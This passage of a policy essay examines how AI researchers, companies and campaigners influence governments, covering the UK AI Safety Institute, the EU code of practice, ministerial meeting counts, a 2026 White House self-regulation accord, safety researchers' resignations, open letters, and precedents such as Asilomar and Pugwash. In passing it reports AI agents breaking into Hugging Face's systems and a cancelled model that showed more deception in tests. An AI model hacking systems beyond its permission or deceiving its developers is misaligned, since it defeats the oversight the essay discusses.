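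Only Bengio and Christiano were appointed for their work in AI research. Three of the other members held national security posts, so the government relied at least as much on people it already employed and trusted as on AI researchers. No trade unionist was appointed. In the same week, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) launched its own taskforce to press for laws protecting workers from harmful uses of AI. The TUC could invite anyone to join, but ministers had no obligation to consult the taskforce.

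At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, keeping Hogarth as chair and the advisory board in place. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute still tests advanced models, one of the Taskforce's main purposes from the start.

The scientists on the board probably don't deserve the credit for this, because the government had provided the money and chosen safety research as the goal months before it appointed them. The progress report that announced their names already called technical evaluations critical and said that a neutral third party should develop them, because companies would otherwise be evaluating themselves. Bengio and Christiano may still have improved the tests or helped to recruit staff. Their appointment may also have reassured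 other researchers that the project was serious.

The Taskforce's employees probably have more influence than its board. Within 11 weeks, by its own account, it had hired researchers with a combined 50 years of experience at the frontier of AI, some of them from DeepMind and Microsoft. It also appointed Yarin Gal, an Oxford academic, as research director, a role that involves helping to decide every day which dangers the staff will look for. Board members give only occasional advice. Governments that want scientific expertise to affect their decisions may therefore do better to hire scientists than to add them to a board.

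### The EU code of practice

The European Commission let far more people take part in preparing its code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. The code is voluntary and explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. In 2024 the Commission's AI Office invited companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups to help draft it. By the Commission's count, nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening meeting that September.

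The participants who answered the open invitation could comment on drafts, but 13 independent experts wrote them. The AI Office had selected these experts to chair or vice-chair four working groups. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk. Rishi Bommasani, who wants the NeurIPS conference to lead scientific consensus on AI, was a vice-chair of another.

By then Bengio sat on the UK board and had agreed to chair an international scientific report on AI safety at the British government's request. He now co-chairs the UN panel. His scientific record could explain each appointment, but each one also makes the next safer for the official who makes it, because few people will criticise the choice of someone other governments already trust. The danger is that bodies that share a leading member may appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

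The model developers also had an advantage over most participants. The Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, on the grounds that they would have to follow the code. There is a good practical reason for this, since people who write a rule about testing need to know how companies run their tests, or they may require something impossible or useless. But a company can use such a meeting to call an expensive requirement unworkable when no independent expert or rival is present to contradict it.

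The workshops gave developers better access, but attendance figures don't measure how much of the text developers changed. The Commission published the final code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so at least one large developer did not get a text it would accept. The other companies' signatures are harder to interpret, because a company might sign a code that its lobbying had weakened or a demanding one that it already followed.

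## Access through AI companies and policy careers

Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice mattered because Meta builds the kind of model the code covers. Officials seek out AI companies partly because a company can give or withhold a promise about its own products. A degree doesn't give a person that power, so a professor who disliked the code could only criticise it.

Companies also control their models and most of the information about them. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, on 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in tests of whether it behaved as intended. Even a distinguished outside scientist could not have cancelled the release, or seen the test results without the company's permission.

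Investment is another attraction. The British government's AI plan of January 2025 set out to attract data centres, and Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) reports that Anthropic's leaders met Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, in January, February and March. They discussed energy supplies and international AI summits, and Kyle explained the decision to rename the AI Safety Institute. He also asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a further discussion of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans at any task. Kyle was therefore seeking information from companies as well as hearing their requests.

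These advantages are a form of institutional standing, so an executive who resigns gives them up.

### Counting ministers' meetings in Britain

The most detailed figures on AI come from lgonza and a co-author's evaluation of ControlAI. Using official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, they found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters. Of these, 314, or nearly five a week, took place at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI. They calculated that DSIT heard 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across government, and none at DSIT.

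The figures are not fully consistent, since 314 against 28 is about 11 to 1. The compilers may have counted meetings for one figure and organisations for the other. They also belong to a group that works with ControlAI, so they had a reason to present ControlAI's opponents as powerful.

Other organisations have made their own counts, though none has exactly the same scope. Black (2026), in *A lobbying imbalance*, quotes a Guardian investigation of the whole technology industry. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption looked only at data centres. europeanpowell (2026), who advised on the group's report, summarises its findings in *Zoned by the Applicants*. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* covers five American companies during the Labour government's first six months.

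| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| lgonza and co-author | October 2024 to December 2025 | Ministers' meetings about AI | At least 530 with industry; 8.7 industry voices to every other voice at DSIT |
| The Guardian | Two years to October 2025 | Ministers' meetings with technology companies and their lobbyists | At least 639, against 75 with groups seeking more protection for children online |
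| Spotlight on Corruption | July 2024 to June 2026 | Organisations at ministers' meetings about data centres | 79.3% businesses, 3.6% think tanks and research institutions, 3% academics |
| Democracy for Sale | July to December 2024 | Ministers' meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 90 |

Business leads by a wide margin in every comparison, but the margin depends on the method. The data-centre figures imply about 3.8 businesses for every other organisation, less than half of lgonza's ratio. Large meetings are especially hard to classify. In July 2025, for example, Kyle met more than 20 organisations in one session, including OpenAI, Nvidia, UK Music and the Royal Society.

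The official records also miss some important contacts, because political advisers do not have to declare their meetings. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* reports that it took 12 months of freedom of information requests to confirm whom Chandra, the prime minister's business adviser, had met. He had met six large technology companies in a year and offered to help the head of Oracle's British business meet the prime minister.

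Even a complete count of meetings would not prove regulatory capture. Meeting interested parties is part of a minister's job, as lgonza acknowledges. Kyle called it the way to "deliver value for the public", according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*. A government that had already decided to pursue growth through AI would meet many AI companies even if none of them changed its mind. The counts also leave out requests that ministers refused, so campaigners may have had fewer meetings partly because they asked for fewer. The industry also does not have a single view. The head of UKAI, which represents British AI firms, complained that ministers were not hearing his members.

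The timing and content of the meetings are better evidence than their number. Research institutes and the Trades Union Congress met ministers about data centres on 9 January 2025, two working days before the government published its AI plan, when it was probably too late to change much. In the three months before another policy paper that November, all 30 organisations that ministers met about AI infrastructure were businesses. City AM also reports that Kyle offered to "advocate" for Amazon with the competition regulator, which was investigating the company at the time and later dropped the case. The offer shows that a minister was willing to help a company, but not that he affected the regulator's decision.

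### The White House lunch

President Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sat on his right and Elon Musk on his left, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson also attended.

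Trump and six of the executives signed the accord on self-regulation. The six were Huang of Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five of the six companies are known mainly for developing advanced models or owning companies that do, while Nvidia's main business is chips.

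The one-page text contains four promises, which NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) sets out. Each company will

- monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor assess it
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

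The monitoring must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). OpenAI's agents had done that to Hugging Face in July. But the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reported that Musk compared it to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each grading only its own.

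Five weeks before the midterm elections, the administration got a response to the summer's safety failures without passing a law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, credited the president's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility". Trump also said the executives had agreed to help make data centres more popular by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs. Voters' anger about data centres had become a campaign issue, so this may have mattered as much to him as the safety promises. Within a week he also announced the Super Intelligence Force.

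It is harder to say what the companies gained. They avoided binding rules, but the lunch probably did not persuade Trump, who had promised that same morning never to "stifle" AI. Amodei had a seat at the president's table and could have withheld his signature, which was valuable because he was the industry's best-known advocate of caution. He still did not get his main demand, that companies slow down. None of the four promises requires it. The text does say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later, and Amodei or anyone else in the room may have helped to secure that sentence. Amodei called the accord "a start".

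### Fellowships, think tanks and jobs in industry

Specialists who do not work for an AI company can get close to lawmakers by temporarily joining their staff, and several US fellowships pay for this. The best-known programme, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run since 1973, requires a doctorate, or a master's degree in engineering and at least three years of professional experience. TechCongress, a newer programme, places people with technical experience in congressional offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks to work on AI and other emerging technologies.

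A congressional fellow can have far more access than a visitor who gets a half-hour meeting. Congressional offices have few technically trained staff, and a fellow paid by an outside organization costs them little. The fellow may brief the member, draft questions for a hearing or suggest witnesses. A doctorate can help someone win the fellowship, but once they start work, their access comes from the office that hosts them.

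The source of the fellows' salaries has caused controversy. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives priority to catastrophic risks and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as discrimination and towards licensing rules that might suit the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Horizon replied that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows held a range of views.

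That reply answers only part of the criticism. A programme can attract like-minded people without screening for them if they hear about it through the same professional networks, and a funder has already shaped the result by choosing which programmes to fund. Members of Congress still decide what to do with the advice, but they have few alternatives to it while Congress pays for so little technical expertise of its own.

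Nobody has measured how much these fellows change policy. Offices that want an AI fellow probably care about AI already, so comparing them with other offices wouldn't isolate the fellows' effect. If more offices wanted fellows than a programme could supply, it could assign fellows by lottery and later compare the bills and hearings of the offices that got one with those of the offices that didn't.

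Think tanks can sometimes help draft policy. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND, a large research organisation, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Drafting is much stronger evidence of influence than a meeting, although the White House may have turned to RAND because it already wanted similar rules. The influence did not last long, since Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

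People also move from government into AI companies. Spotlight on Corruption counted 38 British ministers, senior civil servants and special advisers who took jobs with companies operating in AI between July 2024 and September 2026, according to UA.News' *UK government held 137 business meetings on data centres*. Nine of them came from DSIT. *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026) reported that the former prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and that the former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI.

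The committee that then vetted such appointments warned that Sunak's role could offer "unfair access and influence" and barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic. Sunak said his work would be internal and he would give his earnings to charity. A ban on lobbying doesn't stop a former minister from explaining to colleagues how officials think, which may be much of what a company wants. But contacts in government can lose their value, as they did for the lobbyists when the senators they had worked for left office, and Sunak's party left government in July 2024.

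### Resigning or staying

Working at an AI company also limits what a person can say in public. In autumn 2026, several AI researchers resigned so that they could speak more freely. Jacob Coxon was the first to attract wide attention.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. The post drew more than 125 million views. Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge and spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* quotes a former colleague who called him a "normal researcher". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

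*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning", according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

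Much more eminent people had been giving similar warnings for years. Coxon added an insider's account of what AI researchers said in private, and he had given up money to provide it. Colleagues who kept their jobs then confirmed the account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Lawmakers could easily have dismissed Coxon alone as a disgruntled former employee, but Hubinger's public agreement made that harder.

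Coxon's evidence was narrower than the reaction might suggest. He described his colleagues' fears and the pressure to race, but told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors.

It is also unclear whether Coxon changed any decision. Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for a kill-switch bill he was already promoting. Congressional leaders showed little urgency, and one senior Democrat told Solender that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them. The break-in at Hugging Face had also alarmed people before Coxon spoke, so the attention was not all due to him.

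After leaving Anthropic, Jacob Coxon gained access he had never had as an employee. On 5 October he testified to New York City Council at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin, who wanted new controls on AI. Two other former AI company researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, joined him remotely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

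Coxon only partly supported his host's proposals, telling the council that a kill switch might help for a while but that the world needed a slowdown. Three weeks earlier he had said on television that Congress should "insist and allow" that the companies regulate themselves while it worked on a longer-term framework, as Mint's *'They want to slow down'* reported. Menin rejects self-regulation. Politicians could therefore use Coxon's warning without accepting his advice, much as ControlAI does with warnings from the heads of AI companies.

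In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the framework the company uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. Few professors have had as direct a part in such decisions. He gave up that role in early October and published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that OpenAI's culture was broken and that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside.

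OpenAI responded that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. It may have planned all of this before Robinson left. Robinson may also have had a less attentive audience than Coxon. Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google had resigned within days of Coxon, and Robinson admitted that leaving OpenAI in protest had become "something of a cliché", according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. Each new departure probably attracts less notice than the last unless the person brings new information.

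Yoshua Bengio wants many more people who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies. In October, he addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He conceded that company staff have vastly more information and resources than the public. But he argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model. He also said he had once played down the dangers himself because he wanted to keep doing research he loved.

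Bengio has exceptional access to policymakers without working for an AI company. In September he addressed the UN Security Council, where by his account Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave very similar speeches. That month Canada and Germany gave CAN$300 million to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*. He has therefore obtained government funding as well as a hearing. But he is the most cited computer scientist in the world, and a typical engineer who resigns cannot expect a government grant or an invitation from the Security Council. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, since his letter says that organisations like LawZero lack people.

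The case for staying rests partly on what insiders can prevent. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reportedly said that the model had shown more deception. The cancellation of a planned release is unusually direct evidence that internal safety staff can affect a decision. Political pressure may also have contributed, because the cancellation came the day before the White House lunch. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the day of the lunch.

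Many who stay also believe that if careful people stopped, less careful ones would build superintelligence first. Coxon had heard this argument at Anthropic and rejected it. He considered moving to a safety role there, but decided that even this would make him feel "complicit in the race". The disagreement depends on what would happen after a researcher left. Leaving might make the company's models more dangerous if it could easily replace the researcher with someone less concerned about safety, but might slow the company down if it could not.

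Employees can sometimes speak out without leaving. Hubinger and another Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, both publicly supported Coxon's warning while still employed. Conditions may be different at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared information about rogue agents, and OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that an OpenAI executive was asked about the case at the New York hearing. She said she did not know whether sharing information was the reason for the dismissals, but that the company had strong policies against retaliation. The OpenAI researchers were accused of passing on facts, whereas Hubinger had given an opinion. Officials mostly need facts, since they can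 already get opinions from people such as Bengio.

People who leave AI companies can speak more freely, but their knowledge soon becomes outdated because companies release new models every few months. They may also give up a lot of money. In November, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* noted that Anthropic's stock market listing had made many of its employees millionaires and some billionaires. Those who can sell their shares can now afford to resign, but anyone still waiting for shares to vest has a strong reason to stay.

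## Scientists' joint statements and unofficial diplomacy

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter about slowing AI development, and they did not have to resign to do it. Scientists and public figures outside the companies have signed similar statements since 2023.

A lone professor who predicts human extinction is easy to dismiss as eccentric. When hundreds of prominent people sign the same statement, the claim looks more respectable and each signatory risks less by making it. Journalists cover the statement because of who signed it. Campaigners then cite it to officials, as ControlAI does in its briefings, so it can reach ministers who have never met a signatory.

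People who disagree about many things can sign only a statement of what they agree on, so organisers often have to choose between a long list of names and a specific request.

### Four statements on AI

| Statement | Who signed | What they asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Tens of thousands of people, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems | No laboratory paused |
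| May 2023 statement | AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | Campaigners still cite it, but it proposed no measure that a government could adopt |
| October 2025 statement | More than 700 people at launch and over 50,000 later | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | The British government rejected a ban in 2026 |
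| July 2026 letter | 1,134 AI company employees at launch and 1,324 by early August | US support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development | Several company heads called for a slower pace, but the White House accord did not require one |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, organised the March 2023 letter and the October 2025 statement. According to The Decoder, the letter made headlines and started a debate but had no effect on the industry's pace. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no company could be confident that the others would stop too. The letter did get the idea of a pause mentioned in the Senate.

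The May 2023 statement came from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. Company heads could sign it without changing anything they were doing, which probably helps explain why so many did. Its effect has been indirect, through campaigns such as ControlAI's.

The October 2025 statement had the most varied signatories. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). By the evening of the launch, the Future of Life Institute had more than 15,000 signatures and coverage on Fox, CNBC and CBS. Support from both left and right may make politicians feel safer agreeing with the statement, though Prince Harry's signature is not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

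Its text would also give scientists an unusual collective veto, because the ban would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Whoever measured that consensus would become a powerful gatekeeper, but the short text does not name anyone for that job.

The standing of those who signed the July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", depended on where they worked. All 1,134 of the first day's signatories worked for companies building advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) gave the later total as 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

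The signatories were worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They wanted the means to slow that process if necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. This wording suited people with quite different aims. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

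OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording of the employees' letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a statement quoted in TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that the world may one day need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. OpenAI's involvement makes the request harder for politicians to dismiss as hostile to industry, but it also means that the company helped to write a proposal for controls on itself.

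Altman had already discussed pacing with White House officials, so his access did not come from the letter. The letter also appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which could explain both the signatures and the politicians' interest.

The letter has had little visible effect on US policy. In September the White House science adviser was still warning the UN against new international structures, which is nearly the opposite of what the signatories wanted. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slower pace that month. The letter may have made this easier for them, but Amodei had signed it and Altman had been arguing for this publicly since the summer.

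### Signatories who can refuse to work

Technical staff and researchers have had clearer results when they could withhold something. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes how 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, the company's AI work for the US Defense Department. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

That same April, 50 people pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected one of its centres of developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. By contrast, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed a 2015 letter against autonomous weapons. The letter helped put the subject on the international agenda, but governments did not agree to a ban.

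The 50 boycotters wanted an assurance from a university, which is easier to get than a ban that needs the consent of rival armies. A university can give one in days and give up little, especially if it never planned to build the weapons. But the boycott also threatened KAIST with a real loss. Belfield attributes much of AI researchers' success to this sort of bargaining power, which they had because companies and universities were competing for a small number of specialists.

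The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" made no such threat. Their bargaining power may also be shrinking as AI writes more of the code. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. But a company may depend even more on the few people who can direct that work.

### Epistemic communities

Governments sometimes follow experts who have no power to hurt them. The political scientist Peter Haas developed a well-known theory of when this happens. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject that matters to policy. Its members share four things:

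- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes a problem and which policies would help
- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy project.

The process starts when officials face a problem they don't understand, often after a crisis, and cannot tell which policy would serve their country's interests or even their own. They turn to specialists, who explain causes and effects, rule out some options and may change officials' views of what those interests are. If members of the specialists' network then take posts in ministries and international organisations, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis.

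Haas does not claim that experts always win. Leaders may ask for advice to justify a policy they already want, and blame the experts if it fails. He also accepts that the distribution of power between states strongly limits what any network can achieve.

He separates epistemic communities from interest groups by how they respond to evidence. If new findings undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would continue. Someone who works for a company can still belong to an epistemic community. In the dispute over damage to the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists employed by industry stood by their conclusions despite their company's immediate economic needs.

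Experts are uncertain about the risks of AI and disagree about how serious they are. Many put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Others think that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and some doubt that the danger is real. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about these disagreements and observed that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risks.

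By Haas's definition, AI researchers as a whole are therefore a profession rather than an epistemic community. He says the same of economists, although a school of thought such as the Keynesians can be an epistemic community. The researchers who expect advanced AI to escape human control fit that term better, because they share an explanation of the danger and a policy aim. But an official who dislikes their advice can easily find other qualified researchers who reject it.

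Experts may not need to agree completely to influence policy. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who spread the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground against their rivals. AI researchers who disagree about the chance of extinction might likewise agree that governments need a way to check what developers are doing.

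In 2020 Belfield was fairly optimistic about AI researchers' prospects. He used five conditions for expert influence from Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*:

- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts have access to decision makers.
- They can support their case with respected data, and their goals fit those of existing institutions.
- They get involved early, or while the decisions are still technical.
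- They are credible and more united than their opponents.

He thought AI researchers met all five at the time. But he was unsure whether they would stay united, and he expected their opportunity to shrink as the subject became more political.

In his thesis *Existential Risk*, which covers the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, Kalish (2025) concludes that the AI safety movement gained no lasting influence in either country. He argues that the movement had many features of an epistemic community, but that competition between the two powers pushed its advice aside. American officials were receptive under President Biden and then moved towards deregulation. The Chinese state supported ethical principles for AI but put ideological conformity and national security first.

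Haas would expect governments to seek expert help after a shock like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but the White House turned mainly to company heads and its own officials. This counts against the theory, though not decisively, because companies employ many of the relevant experts and could pass on their views. The UN's scientific panel also studied the break-in, but governments had created the panel before it happened.

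### Asilomar and the pause in DNA research

Biologists once managed the kind of pause that the March 2023 letter asked for. In the early 1970s, they learned to combine DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was working with a virus that carries tumour genes, and a colleague worried that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

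In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to join them in postponing certain experiments. Two of the ten, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had done the first gene-cloning experiment a year before, so they were giving up work of their own. The National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium despite protests from many scientists. Universal compliance is hard to prove, since the letter included no system for checking it.

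About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide what to do next. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed to resume most of the research, with safeguards that matched the estimated risk. For the safest experiments, ordinary precautions such as not eating in the laboratory were enough. The most dangerous permitted experiments required air locks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out, as well as microbes that could not spread beyond the laboratory. Scientists were to keep postponing a few kinds of experiment, including any that cloned DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

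Berg and colleagues asked scientists to use these proposals as a guide until national bodies had written their own codes. The US and British governments had started work before the Asilomar conference. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had created an advisory committee in October 1974, as Berg's letter had suggested, and a British government working party had reported to Parliament a month before the conference. Most of the critical letters about the NIH's draft guidelines complained that they were too lax. The NIH issued the final version in July 1976 and could enforce it without a new law, because it funded the vast majority of the projects and could withdraw the money.

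This is strong evidence that scientists can restrain themselves before officials act. The sequence of events is well documented, and the later guidelines followed the conference's basic approach. But the conditions were favourable. The pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months before the conference. Commercial interest was only beginning, although Stanford was already trying to patent the technique. The people who proposed the pause also did the research, whereas most of those who signed the March 2023 letter had no training run to stop. AI companies also rely on private investment, so no public funder can discipline them as the NIH disciplined biologists.

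Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. AI developers could conclude that early fears are usually exaggerated. Berg believed that the caution had helped the technology succeed, because common rules let research move forward and reassured the public. Some critics object instead that the participants treated the risks as purely technical.

### Pugwash and arms control

The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from countries that were preparing for nuclear war with each other. Twenty-two scientists, including seven Americans and three from the Soviet Union, attended the first conference in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. They came as individuals rather than as government representatives, according to the organisation's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. Unofficial talks like these between people from rival countries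 are called Track II diplomacy.

Private participants can explore an idea without committing their country to it. Many of the scientists also advised their governments, so they could share the idea with officials at home. Credentials mattered a great deal because a Soviet leader was more likely to listen to a respected member of his country's academy of sciences than to an American official.

The organisation says it helped prepare several treaties, but its influence is clearer in some cases than in others. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of using instruments in sealed boxes to detect tremors from nuclear tests. British Pugwash (2025) credits this meeting with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But the treaty still allowed underground tests, which such instruments are best at detecting, so governments did not need the boxes to reach agreement.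 Public fear of radioactive fallout had also put pressure on governments. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, von Hippel (2025) argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the public is engaged, and gives this treaty as an example.

The best evidence for Pugwash's influence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists had concluded that such defences could make war more likely. If one country built them, its rival could respond by building enough extra warheads to overwhelm them. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to attack first, because its defences would then face only the missiles that survived the attack.

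In a study of Track II diplomacy, Rani finds strong evidence that the Americans changed some Soviet scientists' minds. Two Americans who met the head of the Soviet delegation before and after further informal talks said he was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. The scientists had few other chances to argue about this face to face.

It is much harder to show that the Soviet scientists changed their government's policy. They had connections to the leadership, but very little evidence survives of what they told Soviet leaders, who could have heard the same arguments from American officials. These leaders also wanted an arms control agreement and may have already decided that missile defences would not work. Rani considers it about equally likely that the scientists' arguments were crucial and that the leaders would have accepted limits without them.

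Participants made larger claims. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet member, listed six treaties that he believed had resulted from Pugwash proposals, according to archive material presented at ICTP, a physics institute in Italy. He was assessing his own movement for the Soviet Academy of Sciences, so he had reason to judge it favourably. Testimony from politicians is more persuasive. Open Philanthropy, summarising a review of the historical literature, reports that Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, one of Pugwash's leaders, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons.

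Pugwash was also cheap. Its American branch spent about $20,500 in 1964, so even a small chance of influencing a nuclear treaty would have been worth the money.

Only governments could make the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty binding. Their negotiators agreed how many defensive sites each country could have, and their armed forces had to accept the limits. The scientists could not prevent the United States from withdrawing in 2002.

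### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest equivalent to Pugwash for AI. Bengio and Russell started the series in 2023 with two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award. The nonprofit that runs the meetings, the Safe AI Forum, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The table is based on the organisers' account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

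| Meeting | What the participants called for | Contact with officials |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Took place just before the British government's AI Safety Summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks | Participants met senior Chinese officials and company heads |
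| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification | Participants presented the statement to policymakers |
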